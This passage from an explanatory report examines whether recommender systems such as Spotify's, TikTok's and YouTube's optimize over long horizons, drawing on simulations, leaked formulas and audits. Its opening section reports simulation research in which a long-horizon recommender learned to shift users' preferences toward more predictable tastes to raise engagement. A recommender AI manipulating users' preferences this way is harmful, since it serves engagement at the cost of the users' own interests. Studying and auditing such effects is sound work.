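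Carroll and colleagues, whose model of shifting preferences provided the basic case for concern about long horizons, also proposed a way to estimate such shifts before a company deploys a recommender. They train a neural network on the lists past users saw and the items they chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and an assumed formula converts those preferences into the probability of each choice. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers judge the network by how well it predicts choices. To forecast a new recommender's effect, they have it produce the next list, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat.

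They then need a standard for judging the shift. They ask how much the items that users chose under a recommender would have appealed to them if they had kept their original preferences, or if their preferences had developed under random recommendations. The totals for their simulated users were:

| Recommender | Appeal to users' preferences at the time | Appeal to their original preferences | Appeal to preferences formed under random recommendations |
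|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalized for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, using items that its users would on average have found slightly unappealing at the start. The penalty removed most of that shift in preferences and lowered engagement to slightly below the myopic recommender's level.

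These figures use the simulated users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues had to rely on their trained network instead, the long-horizon recommender scored 1.28 and 2.05 in the last two columns, so the network missed much of the problem. It still ranked the penalized recommender well above the unpenalized one.

The simulated users follow an economic theory in which people drift toward preferences that are convenient given what they expect to see. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could gain by shifting users toward those tastes. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on this incentive, and that real settings may differ.

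An outsider could train a similar network on donated histories if the files listed the items each user passed over. Forecasting how a particular recommender will affect people also requires that recommender, or a good imitation, to generate the next list. Even then, the forecast only estimates an effect, and a myopic recommender can have the same effect.

In all of these simulations, recommendations influence users by design. The simulations are good evidence that a recommender can learn through training to use such an influence where it exists, but they provide no evidence of how large it is in real people.

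### Spotify's sixty-day forecast

Spotify runs a recommender that its designers openly built to optimize over months. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes how it chooses podcasts and reports that it now makes recommendations to hundreds of millions of listeners.

The direct approach is to estimate how much each recommendation changes a person's total listening over the following 60 days. Maystre and colleagues compare this to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. They tried it on data from an experiment with two ranking methods that they had good reason to think differed in the long run. They could not tell the two apart by total podcast listening, even with 2.56 million recommendations for each. The statistical error was more than 350 times that of their own method. Because error shrinks with the square root of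 the sample size, the direct approach would have needed over 120,000 times as much data to match it.

Their solution was to follow only the recommended show. They reasoned that recommendations do lasting good mainly by helping people form a habit with a particular podcast. For shows the listener has never tried, the score is

score = P(listen) × (1 + expected return days)

where P(listen) is the probability that the person plays the show if Spotify recommends it. The 1 counts the first day of listening, and the expected return days are the further days, within about 60, on which the person comes back to that show. In an invented example, a celebrity interview has a 10% chance of a listen and two expected return days, so it scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. A daily language course has a 6% chance and nine return days, so it scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.60. Spotify's older method, which ranked by P(listen) alone,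 would have recommended the interview.

To predict return days, the team looked at people who had discovered each show more than 60 days earlier, counted how often they came back to it, and related those counts to their tastes. The long horizon is therefore in the training data. When somebody opens the app, the software multiplies two predictions for each show and picks the show with the highest score, without searching through possible futures. This is the same use of a proxy as in the previous section, except that here the designers have explained what the proxy is for.

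The calculation weights every day in the window equally and excludes everything afterwards. The team considered a daily γ of 59/60, which has a similar horizon, but chose the fixed window partly because they could measure it in an experiment. They also assumed that recommending one show does not affect listening to others, which they doubt is strictly true, and that the rest of the app works as before.

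In the first experiment, users in 12 countries each received one recommendation in a home-screen banner. Among users for whom the choice of method made a difference, those in the long-horizon group spent 81% more minutes with the recommended show over 60 days than those in the control group, and listened to it on 32% more days. The median rose by a similar proportion, so the result is not due to a few enthusiasts. However, fewer people in the long-horizon group tried the recommended show.

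The second experiment changed a whole row of podcast recommendations for nine weeks. By the eighth week, total podcast listening in the app was 1.7% higher than in the control group, and 5.4% more people had made what the researchers defined as a lasting discovery. The gain built up over many weeks, so an early measurement would have understated it.

Very little of this would have been visible from outside. The banner experiment tested four methods, and for about 37% of users all four picked the same show. For those users, a record of what appeared on the screen could not have shown whether the objective was 60-day or immediate. For the rest, an auditor could use donated listening histories to estimate which podcasts people tend to return to, then check whether Spotify promotes those shows more than their immediate appeal would justify. If it does, that would be consistent with the published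 formula, but also with an editorial preference for series with loyal audiences.

The measurement problem is worse for outsiders than for Spotify. Comparing Maya and Leo required knowing how much a post adds to each user's future value to the platform. If Spotify could not measure that effect on total listening with millions of recommendations, a panel of a few thousand volunteers cannot realistically measure it.

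Spotify's horizon is also unusually long among the systems that Maystre and colleagues reviewed. A YouTube system optimized engagement until the end of a viewing session. A research system for news used a discount factor of 0.4 per recommendation, and one for products used 0.9. Even at 0.9, the seventh recommendation ahead counts less than half as much as the current one. A company's announcement that it uses reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that its system optimizes over weeks.

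### TikTok's stated goals and its formula

The public has seen a set of goals and a formula for TikTok's algorithm, but no account of how the goals lead to the formula. In December 2021, Ben Smith's New York Times column *How TikTok reads your mind* described an internal document that listed four main goals for the algorithm: "user value," "long-term user value," "creator value," and "platform value."

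A TikTok spokeswoman confirmed that the leaked document was authentic. Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* quotes Smith's account that TikTok's engineers in Beijing wrote it for colleagues without technical training, under the heading "TikTok Algo 101". According to *What makes TikTok tick*, the employee who leaked it was disturbed that TikTok was distributing content that could encourage self-harm.

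According to Smith's summary of the leaked document, quoted in Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is to keep you*, TikTok's "ultimate goal" is to add daily active users. To reach it, the company had chosen to optimize for retention (whether a user comes back) and time spent.

The formula, as We Got This Covered reproduces it, is

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

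The equation appears to be a weighted sum like X's, in which each V is the value TikTok attaches to a result and E is the expected viewing time. The engineers warned that this version was highly simplified but said the full equation followed the same logic.

Retention, one of the two measures TikTok had chosen to optimize, does not appear in the formula. Every term concerns what one viewer will do with one video now. Observers would call the system myopic if they had only the formula, but would say it optimizes for the long run if they had only the list of goals. Both descriptions are correct if TikTok's engineers set the V values to whatever brought people back. The published extracts do not show how the engineers set them, or whether the full equation contained a prediction of return visits. TikTok's public *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system* describes the score as an estimate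 of how likely the user is to interact with a video, which fits the formula but gives no information about retention.

An auditor could mistake the pursuit of "creator value" for an attempt to bring the viewer back. If TikTok gives a newcomer's video a slot that a more gripping video could have filled, it may be giving up watch time tonight to keep the newcomer posting. Boutilier and colleagues argue that a recommender that ignores creators' interests can end up serving viewers worse in the long run.

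Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the leaked TikTok document for the Times, found little detail in it about how TikTok makes its predictions. In an email quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021), he called the recommendation engine "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He attributed the company's advantage to its enormous amount of data and its highly engaged users.

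The formula had been public for about eleven months before anyone confirmed that TikTok used it. According to Pixel Envy, Zeyi Yang of the news site Protocol found that a document with the same formula and wording had appeared on Chinese platforms in January 2021. Its author had hidden the app's name, but several clues pointed to Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. The formula describes the system as it stood in 2021.

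### Company experiments as an outer loop

Teams usually connect a myopic ranking formula to a goal like retention by using experiments to decide which changes to launch. This resembles population-based training, with competing versions of the ranker as the learners and the launch decision as the step that copies the winners. Each version can have a discount factor γ of 0 while the process as a whole favours versions for their later effects.

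In the opening example, video A gets 10 minutes of viewing tonight, while video B gets 4 tonight and 12 next week. The existing ranker scores only tonight's minutes, so it picks A. An engineer who wants to help new creators proposes a bonus worth 7 minutes for videos that people tend to subscribe after watching. This raises B's score to 11, and the ranker picks it instead. If the company tests the change for one night, viewing falls from 10 minutes to 4 and the company drops the idea. If it tests for two weeks, viewing rises from 10 minutes to 16 and the company keeps it. Although the engineer was not thinking about return visits and the ranker cannot represent them, the length of the test determines whether next week's viewing counts, as a discount factor would.

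Krueger and colleagues found the same dependence when cooperation appeared only if their alternative outer method added up rewards over more than one round.

To measure delayed effects, the outer loop also needs each version to keep the users it has influenced. In Spotify's nine-week experiment, every user stayed in the same group throughout, so a method that helped people form habits was credited with those habits. If a company reshuffled its users among versions every day, the extra viewing a version caused a week later would be spread across all the versions, and the test would largely miss it. This reshuffling is context swapping applied to people, and it would hide most delayed effects, good and bad.

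It is uncertain how strongly real companies select for long-run results. Population-based training had its largest effect with big populations and frequent selection, whereas a product team may compare a handful of versions over several weeks. Long-run effects are also hard to measure. Maystre and colleagues report that even substantial, lasting changes to recommendations are often indistinguishable from ordinary noise in user behaviour. A company that tries to keep only the changes that raise retention can therefore end up keeping many that merely coincided with a chance rise.

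Researchers have begun to automate the loop. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) divides learning into levels that run at different speeds. The fast level learns to rank items from plentiful feedback such as clicks. The slow level learns from weekly return visits or subscription renewals, and only decides which version of the fast ranker to run. It might select a stronger filter against clickbait, or different weights on likes and purchases, and it can choose differently for different users. The slow level needs little data because the fast level has already done most of the learning. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, 49 of which the system could learn from short-term feedback, the method reduced the long-term data needed by about 98%. Rastogi and colleagues found it effective on three tasks involving recommenders and conversational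 systems.

An outside observer can't separate the effects of a ranker from those of the process that selected it. A rival of Spotify's that kept only the ranking bonuses that did well in 60-day tests could end up recommending many of the same podcasts as Spotify. Saving the feed before and after every update would not distinguish the two companies, because nearly all users see only the versions that won. The rejected versions, which are in a company's experiment records, are more revealing. If a company repeatedly rejected changes that raised same-day viewing because they lowered return visits two months later, its horizon was at least two months, even if every ranker it deployed had a γ of 0.

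## YouTube: do recommendations lead viewers toward extreme content?

Unlike Spotify, YouTube has published only general descriptions of its recommender, so auditors have no stated formula to check. Many have instead tested the claim that its recommendations lead viewers toward extreme content. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube appeared to "constantly up the stakes", taking viewers from Donald Trump rallies to white supremacist rants and from jogging to ultramarathons. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern of increasingly extreme recommendations a rabbit hole. In a filter bubble, by contrast, recommendations only resemble what the viewer has already watched.

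Finding a filter bubble or a rabbit hole would not settle how far ahead YouTube's recommender optimizes. A myopic ranker can produce a filter bubble by matching viewers' current tastes, and it would also produce a rabbit hole if viewers tended to click on something slightly stronger than the last thing they watched. A long-horizon ranker might lead viewers toward extremes because committed viewers watch more in later months, or away from them because angry viewers eventually leave.

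### Comment trails and recommendation links

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues carried out what they believed was the first large quantitative audit of the claim. They compared mainstream media channels with three political communities, using a sample of 349 channels and 72 million comments. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. The "alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the "alt-right" openly promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate.

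The researchers checked whether people who had commented only on videos from the two milder communities later commented on alt-right videos. Of those who fitted this description in 2017 and were still commenting in 2018, about 12% had commented on alt-right videos, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on mainstream media channels. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on videos from the milder communities.

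These trails are good evidence that people moved, but a comment does not record how its author found the video. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who clicked on them at random. When the simulated viewer started from an alt-lite channel and followed YouTube's lists of related channels, it came across an alt-right channel within five clicks about once in 25 attempts. When it followed recommended videos instead, this happened about once in 2,000 attempts. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because more than three quarters of the recommendations led to videos outside the sample, and the simulation left these out.

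The main objection is that the researchers collected these recommendations without logging in to an account, so the recommendations weren't personalized. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that personalized ones might have looked completely different. The comments also went back more than a decade, but the recommendations all came from the summer of 2019, so they cannot explain how people moved toward extreme content in 2016.

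### Sock puppets with a political history

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) gave 100,000 sock puppets a watch history that YouTube could respond to. Each puppet watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right, for 30 seconds each. It then recorded its homepage and, starting from a randomly chosen video, followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times. The researchers scored each video's slant from −1 (left) to +1 (right) based on which well-known partisans were followed by the people who tweeted it.

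The homepage recommendations matched the puppets' watch histories. The first recommended video was very right 65.5% of the time for very-right puppets and very left 58% of the time for very-left puppets. Across the eight videos visible without scrolling, the shares were 48% and 33.6%, respectively.

By the twentieth video in the trail, very-right puppets were getting 37% more very-right videos than at the start. That rise alone doesn't show gradual escalation, because the starting video was picked at random and the share would rise as soon as YouTube took any account of the puppet's history. The share was highest at the first recommendation, at 1.7 times the starting level, which fits immediate matching better than gradual escalation, although Haroon and colleagues thought the overall pattern pointed to a further increase. There was no such rise for very-left puppets.

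Extremity itself hardly changed over the trail. The average slant of the very-right videos that very-right puppets watched went from +0.77 to +0.79, and on the left it went from −0.75 to −0.79. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reported somewhat larger shifts, from +0.78 to +0.83 and from −0.80 to −0.86, and concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The published version calls the shifts substantively small.

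The increase was clearer for recommendations from 4,150 channels that other researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. Their share rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. About 36% of puppets came across at least one. This is consistent with the low share at each step, because a 2% chance at each of 20 steps would expose about one puppet in three.

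Puppets with centrist histories received more of these recommendations than puppets with moderately left-wing ones, so matching political taste cannot be the whole explanation. The recommendations may have been part of a plan, or they may have drifted without one. The training videos came from 1,256 channels belonging to politicians, journalists and news outlets, while the recommendations led to more than 100,000 channels, some of which were bound to be on the list.

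### Bots that replay a real viewer's history

A sock puppet's recommendations do not show what a person with the same history would have watched without them. Suppose a viewer's own choices average 0.20 on a scale where positive numbers are right-wing, and a sock puppet with the same history that follows YouTube's recommendations averages 0.12. An ordinary audit would record only the 0.12 and report that YouTube recommends right-wing videos, even though following the recommendations would have made the viewer's average less right-wing.

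Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an audit to make this comparison. They extracted sequences of 120 YouTube videos that people had watched from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. They selected 125 sequences, 32 from viewers of centrist news and 93 from viewers of mostly far-right news. The far-right group accounted for only about 1% of all the extracted sequences.

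For each sequence, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos in the original order, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. Then they separated:

- The control bot continued with the 60 videos that the real viewer had watched next.
- The "up next" bot always took the first video in the sidebar.
- The random sidebar bot picked from the top 30 videos there.
- The random homepage bot picked from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

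The researchers repeated the procedure up to three times per viewer, because YouTube gives different recommendations even to identical accounts. They scored each video's partisanship by its channel, then subtracted each recommendation-following bot's score from the control bot's score. They called the difference the viewer's preference, which would be 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 in the invented example.

The bots differed little for centrist viewers. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the viewers had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Each far-right video in the shared history added 0.002 to 0.003 to the gap, so 30 of them would add 0.06 to 0.09, a substantial difference given that the partisanship scores had a standard deviation of 0.08. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate. Results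 were similar for far-left viewers, and for far-right bots that also subscribed to the viewer's three favourite channels.

Earlier work had found that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession go on to watch more partisan content, but it was unclear whether the viewer or the recommender was responsible. Hosseinmardi and colleagues examined these bursts by looking at viewers who had watched two, three or four far-right videos among the last six in the history they shared with the bots. These viewers generally went on to watch more partisan content than the bots that followed recommendations, and the gap grew with the size of the burst. The exception was that, after a burst of two videos, there was no clear difference between viewers and bots that followed "up next". The researchers concluded that a burst reflects a change in what the viewer wants rather than a sudden increase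 in far-right recommendations.

In a second experiment, bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to videos from a centrist's. The sidebar lost its far-right slant after about 30 centrist videos, regardless of the length of the earlier history. The homepage adjusted more slowly, particularly after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. A recommender tuned to keep people watching would adapt to a change in taste at any value of γ, so we can infer little about its planning horizon from how quickly it adjusts.

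The subtraction can miss influence that predates the experiment, which matters more for long horizons than for short ones. The control bot's videos came from someone who had been using YouTube with its recommendations switched on, possibly for years. If those recommendations had gradually moved the viewer to the right, the viewing history would already reflect that shift, and the calculation would count it as preference. A recommender that had shifted someone's tastes over several years could therefore appear to moderate them now. The experiment estimates what would happen if a viewer let YouTube choose their videos from today, but not whether YouTube helped to form their tastes.

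### A panel of real viewers

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) tracked 1,181 Americans as they chose what to watch. Between July and December 2020, participants answered a survey and installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they opened and the recommendations YouTube showed them, for a median of 133 days. The researchers recruited extra participants who used YouTube heavily or had expressed racial or gender resentment, then weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

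About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an "alternative" channel, a category close to what other researchers call anti-woke, and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel. Just 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

Most views of these videos came from people who already subscribed to similar channels. Subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of alternative videos, and the equivalent figure for extremist videos was 85%. About half the views of both kinds came through links from outside YouTube, such as other social media sites, compared with about 41% for ordinary videos. Once people were watching, YouTube did recommend similar videos; 48% of the recommendations beside alternative videos were for other alternative videos.

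Chen and colleagues then counted possible rabbit holes by applying four conditions in turn:

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video views | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It took them to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
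| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only one view in 10,000 met all four conditions. The researchers also found no trend toward alternative or extremist videos in longer sessions. These findings are strong evidence that YouTube was not steering large numbers of desktop viewers to such channels in late 2020.

The last two conditions exclude people who had gone looking for this material, but they would also exclude most of the recommendations in a successful long-term path. Suppose a recommendation introduces someone to an alternative channel, they subscribe, and over the next four months YouTube recommends 50 more videos of the same type. The table would include only the first video. If the person had subscribed before July 2020, it would include none of them.

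The survey data have a similar problem with timing. Participants who had scored high on hostile sexism in a 2018 survey spent far more time on alternative and extremist channels in 2020, which suggests that their taste for such content came first. But Chen and colleagues point out that YouTube might have introduced some of them to it, and strengthened their resentment, before they answered the 2018 questions. The researchers treat their count as a lower bound.

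### What has changed since 2019

In 2019 YouTube announced changes to reduce recommendations of "borderline" content, meaning content that comes close to breaking its rules. The company says watch time from recommendations of such content and of harmful misinformation fell by half. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had checked these claims independently using data on people's behaviour. Their panel and the counterfactual bots both came after the changes, so neither can show whether the warnings of 2018 were correct at the time. Testing that would require the old recommender, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues know of no way to recreate it. Their own bots ran in early 2023, so those results are becoming dated too.

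Outsiders have also lost some of their tools. Audits of YouTube multiplied largely because its programming interface offered functions that suited them, which it no longer offers, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025).

Liu and colleagues partly avoided the problem of a changing platform by building their own site that looked like YouTube. They used it in four experiments with 8,883 people to test whether slanted recommendations change opinions. In the first three, people watched up to five real videos about gun control or the minimum wage and chose each new one from four recommendations. Some people got two recommendations from each side of the debate, while others got three from the same side as the video they had just watched, a stronger slant than the researchers had found on YouTube.

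The slanted version changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos chosen was about 12 percentage points lower with the slanted version than with a balanced mix. Most effects on opinion were too small to distinguish from zero, and the largest detected was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and this made no detectable difference to their views.

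Training can reward a recommender for shifting opinions only if its recommendations shift them. Liu and colleagues found little sign of such shifts after an average of 23 minutes of viewing. They caution that months or years of exposure could have larger effects, and that they could have missed effects on a small, susceptible group.

A more recent audit, of language rather than extremism, found that YouTube's recommendations departed from a viewer's apparent taste. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) used sock puppets to imitate children in Kyrgyzstan, where many parents worry that YouTube is teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. A puppet that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to receive fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a user with no history. The results were similar in the capital and in a village where people rarely speak Russian.

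If more children's videos are available in Russian, a long-horizon recommender might gain by moving a child toward Russian, the incentive Carroll and colleagues described. But a myopic ranker could give the same recommendations if most children who watched those cartoons went on to watch Russian ones, because Russian cartoons would then be the most likely to get the next click. The audit shows that the recommendations did not follow the language preference the puppet had signalled, but it does not show why.

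### What a few dozen videos can reveal about months

Several of these findings show only how well YouTube matches a viewer's existing taste: the partisan homepages, the quick adjustment to centrist viewing and the recommendations that subscribers receive. If YouTube were following a planned path toward extremes, what it offers the same viewer would have to change over time. The relevant evidence is the slant along the 20-video trail, the gap between bots over 60 videos and the panel's comparison of long and short sessions. All three are evidence against a rapid shift toward extremes, but much weaker evidence against a slow one.

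A short test can miss a slow change. Suppose recommendations become more right-wing by 0.0001 per video on the scale from −1 to +1. Over 20 videos the change would be 0.002, a tenth of the shift that Haroon and colleagues called small. Over six months at ten videos a day, or about 1,800 videos, it would be 0.18. The test with counterfactual bots could also miss a slow change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that the gap between viewer and recommender stayed roughly constant, with an estimated change per video that rounds to 0.000. A change of 0.0004 would also round to 0.000, but it would add up to 0.024 over 60 videos.

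Assuming that a small shift continues indefinitely would be just as wrong, because a short trail does not show where the drift stops. The very-right puppets' videos moved by 0.02 over 20 steps. At that rate, a viewer who watched ten videos a day would reach the end of the scale in less than a month, which nobody has observed.

Elapsed time may matter as well as the number of videos watched. To make their experiment feasible, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. They doubted that this changed YouTube's response but could not rule it out. A recommender might treat someone differently after a week away, for instance because it predicts that they may stop using the site. Bots that are never away that long cannot trigger this treatment.

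A short test could still detect some kinds of planning, such as that of the recommender Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated, which gave up clicks and recovered them within 30 posts. But recommending more extreme videos need not mean giving up any clicks, because the more extreme video may also be the one the viewer most wants to watch now.

To look for long-horizon optimization on YouTube, an auditor would need to know how likely the viewer was to watch each recommended video and each video YouTube could have shown instead. Chen and colleagues' panel comes closest to providing this data, since it recorded what YouTube showed and what people chose over several months. It could not record the candidates that YouTube ranked too low to show.

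## TikTok: audits with automated accounts

YouTube viewers usually choose their next video from a list of recommendations, whereas TikTok's For You page, the feed that opens with the app, selects a video and starts playing it. An automated account can therefore record every video the feed selects, in order. The account has only a few ways to respond, such as watching, skipping, liking or following, so it is fairly easy to run two accounts that behave identically except for one action.

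### Pairs of accounts that differ in one action

Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran pairs of automated accounts between June and August 2021. Both accounts in a pair used TikTok's website at the same time on the same computer. One only scrolled through 90 or 150 posts, while the other scrolled through the same number and also performed one action, such as liking posts with certain hashtags. Each pair completed about 20 sessions, and the researchers measured how quickly the two feeds diverged.

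They first had to find out how much two feeds differ when the accounts behave identically. In 11 control pairs, where both accounts only scrolled, 66% to 70% of the posts still differed. A difference between two feeds therefore shows nothing by itself, so Boeker and Urman looked for differences that grew faster than in the control pairs. The share of differing posts grew by these average amounts, in percentage points per session:

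| What the second account did | Sessions of 90 posts | All sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Only scrolled (control) | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Liked some posts | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Varied how long it watched some posts | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Followed some creators | 2.03 | 1.59 |

Following had by far the strongest effect. The effects of liking and watching were so close that their order depends on which sessions are averaged. The paper ranks liking second in its abstract but watching second in its conclusion.

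This ranking shows which actions change the feed, but not whether TikTok's response to a follow is meant to increase immediate viewing or return visits.

### The same audit three and a half years later

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat this study and parts of *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024). This took about nine person-months over five months. The published code for the first study lacked essential parts, and the link to the second study's code no longer worked. TikTok had also changed, with about one item in four now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream. Some of the original bots had looked for videos about a 2021 sports event, which TikTok was unlikely to recommend in 2025.

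The new audit ran in January and February 2025, again with paired accounts on TikTok's website. Each account went through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. The audit used 17 set-ups: one control, four that varied the account's location, seven that varied watching time, three that varied likes and two that varied follows.

This time, watching videos for longer did the most to make feeds differ. Mosnar and colleagues compared the first 125 videos with the last 125, counting two videos as similar if they shared a hashtag. The feeds of paired accounts became 2.06% less similar when one account watched random videos for longer, and 1.35% less similar when it chose those videos by interest. When one account used likes or follows instead, the feeds stayed about as similar or became more similar, by 9.06% for random likes. The changes for watching are small and come from only a few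 pairs of accounts.

A different measure reversed the ranking. Personalized feeds should contain more niche videos, so the researchers also checked how far the average number of plays per video fell between the first 125 videos and the last 125:

| What the second account did | Fall for the control account | Fall for the second account |
|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | 18% | 67% |
| Watched random videos for longer | 38% | 2% |
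| Liked videos that matched set interests | 66% | 64% |
| Watched videos that matched set interests for longer | 64% | 70% |

When personalization was measured by popularity, random likes and follows personalized the feed most, while watching random videos for longer seemed to make it less personal. An auditor who had chosen only one of the two measures in advance would have reported a clear answer that the other measure contradicted.

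The two studies also measured the similarity of identical accounts' feeds differently. Mosnar and colleagues found a 10% overlap in hashtags, whereas the 35% figure from 2021 is for overlap in posts. They concluded from the lower figure that TikTok's recommendations had become more diverse, but the two figures are not comparable.

A third measure seemed more relevant to planning. Mosnar and colleagues tracked the share of recommended videos that carried hashtags an account was interested in. The share rose steadily for accounts that watched those videos for longer. For accounts that liked them, it fell at first, then rose sharply after around 1,000 videos. The researchers interpreted this as TikTok first exploring other topics, then exploiting what it had learned.

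Exploration gives up some appeal now for information that is useful later, so the objective of a system with a discount factor of 0 does not reward it. Engineers can still make a myopic ranker explore through a fixed rule, such as taking one video in ten from an unfamiliar topic, and TikTok has said that it deliberately mixes in different types of content. The later rise is also based on little data, because each account has only 1,000 videos, from four sessions of 250.

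### Unregistered likes and banned accounts

After the audit, Mosnar and colleagues used the GDPR, the European data protection law, to request TikTok's records of the bots' accounts. The watch histories matched what the bots had done almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected.

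Watching may therefore have come first because it was the only action TikTok's recommender used. The apparent exploration is also in doubt, since an account whose likes never registered would have given TikTok the same data as its control. The gap may be recent, because Boeker and Urman also used the website and found a strong effect of following in 2021. Likes are not always ignored either, since Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, steered TikTok's feed toward chosen topics through interactions such as liking.

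Watching videos is also not always enough to train an account. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (Yan and Wu, 2026) reports a pilot in which accounts that passively watched partisan videos did not get meaningfully partisan feeds. The researchers then had the accounts search for well-known partisan channels before watching their videos. They also checked each account's feed before the main experiment and found that 17 of the 20 trained accounts had the intended political leaning. Without this check, they would have counted the other three as evidence of how TikTok treats accounts it identifies as partisan.

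Bot detection causes other errors. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the audit could not go ahead. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) could use only 323 of its 567 runs, partly because of bans and partly because of internet outages. The researchers had planned to continue past the January 2025 inauguration, but tighter bot detection stopped them in November 2024.

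Bans can bias results as well as reduce the amount of data. Most of the 15 later bans in Mosnar and colleagues' audit affected accounts that had not liked or followed anything. If detection removes accounts that behave in some ways more often than others, the surviving accounts are not a representative sample of those the researchers created.

Avoiding detection also changes how the bots behave. Ibrahim and colleagues' bots watched ten videos, then paused for an hour to avoid looking automated. A system that optimized for return visits might respond to when an account leaves and comes back, but the researchers didn't choose this schedule to test for that.

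### Sixteen days of drift

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), the longest of these audits, looked directly for gradual change. It ran 68 accounts for up to 16 days each, in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account simulated an interest in flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics. Most also simulated a stance for or against the topic, or a right-leaning or left-leaning stance for politics.

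On the first day, each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and bookmarked at least 25 matching videos. It then spent about an hour a day on the For You page. The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to classify whether each video matched the account's interests, based on the video's description and transcript. The account watched, liked and bookmarked the matches and skipped everything else after a second or two. For all but four accounts, cooking videos also counted as matches, which gave the researchers a neutral topic for comparison.

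In tests, the model identified the polarising topics correctly at least 95% of the time and the stances at least 90% of the time. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) argues that a model's biases cancel out in comparisons between accounts with the same persona, but they might not in comparisons between topics.

The researchers measured three kinds of drift:

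- **Preference-aligned drift** is a change in the share of videos that match the account's interests. Among 32 accounts that had searched for both cooking and a polarising topic, this share rose quickly to around 70%.
- **Polarisation-topic drift** is a change in the balance between the polarising topic and cooking. For those 32 accounts, nearly all the matching videos were about cooking. Another 32 accounts had searched only for their polarising topic. Over the whole audit, they received 6 videos about climate change, 126 about vaccines, 735 about flat-earth theory and 5,117 about US politics. (An appendix gives lower counts, in the same order.) Cooking gradually took over the first three groups' feeds but never overtook politics in the fourth.
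- **Polarisation-stance drift** is a change in the balance between the two sides of a topic. Political accounts with one stance mostly received videos that agreed with it, with no drift. Four accounts watched both sides. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning), their political videos moved from about −0.7 to −0.8, or from roughly 85% left-leaning to 90%.

The evidence for this last drift is weak. The test for a left-leaning preference gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²², but the data came from only four accounts. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) warns that treating videos as independent observations, instead of grouping them by account, can create or remove an apparent finding.

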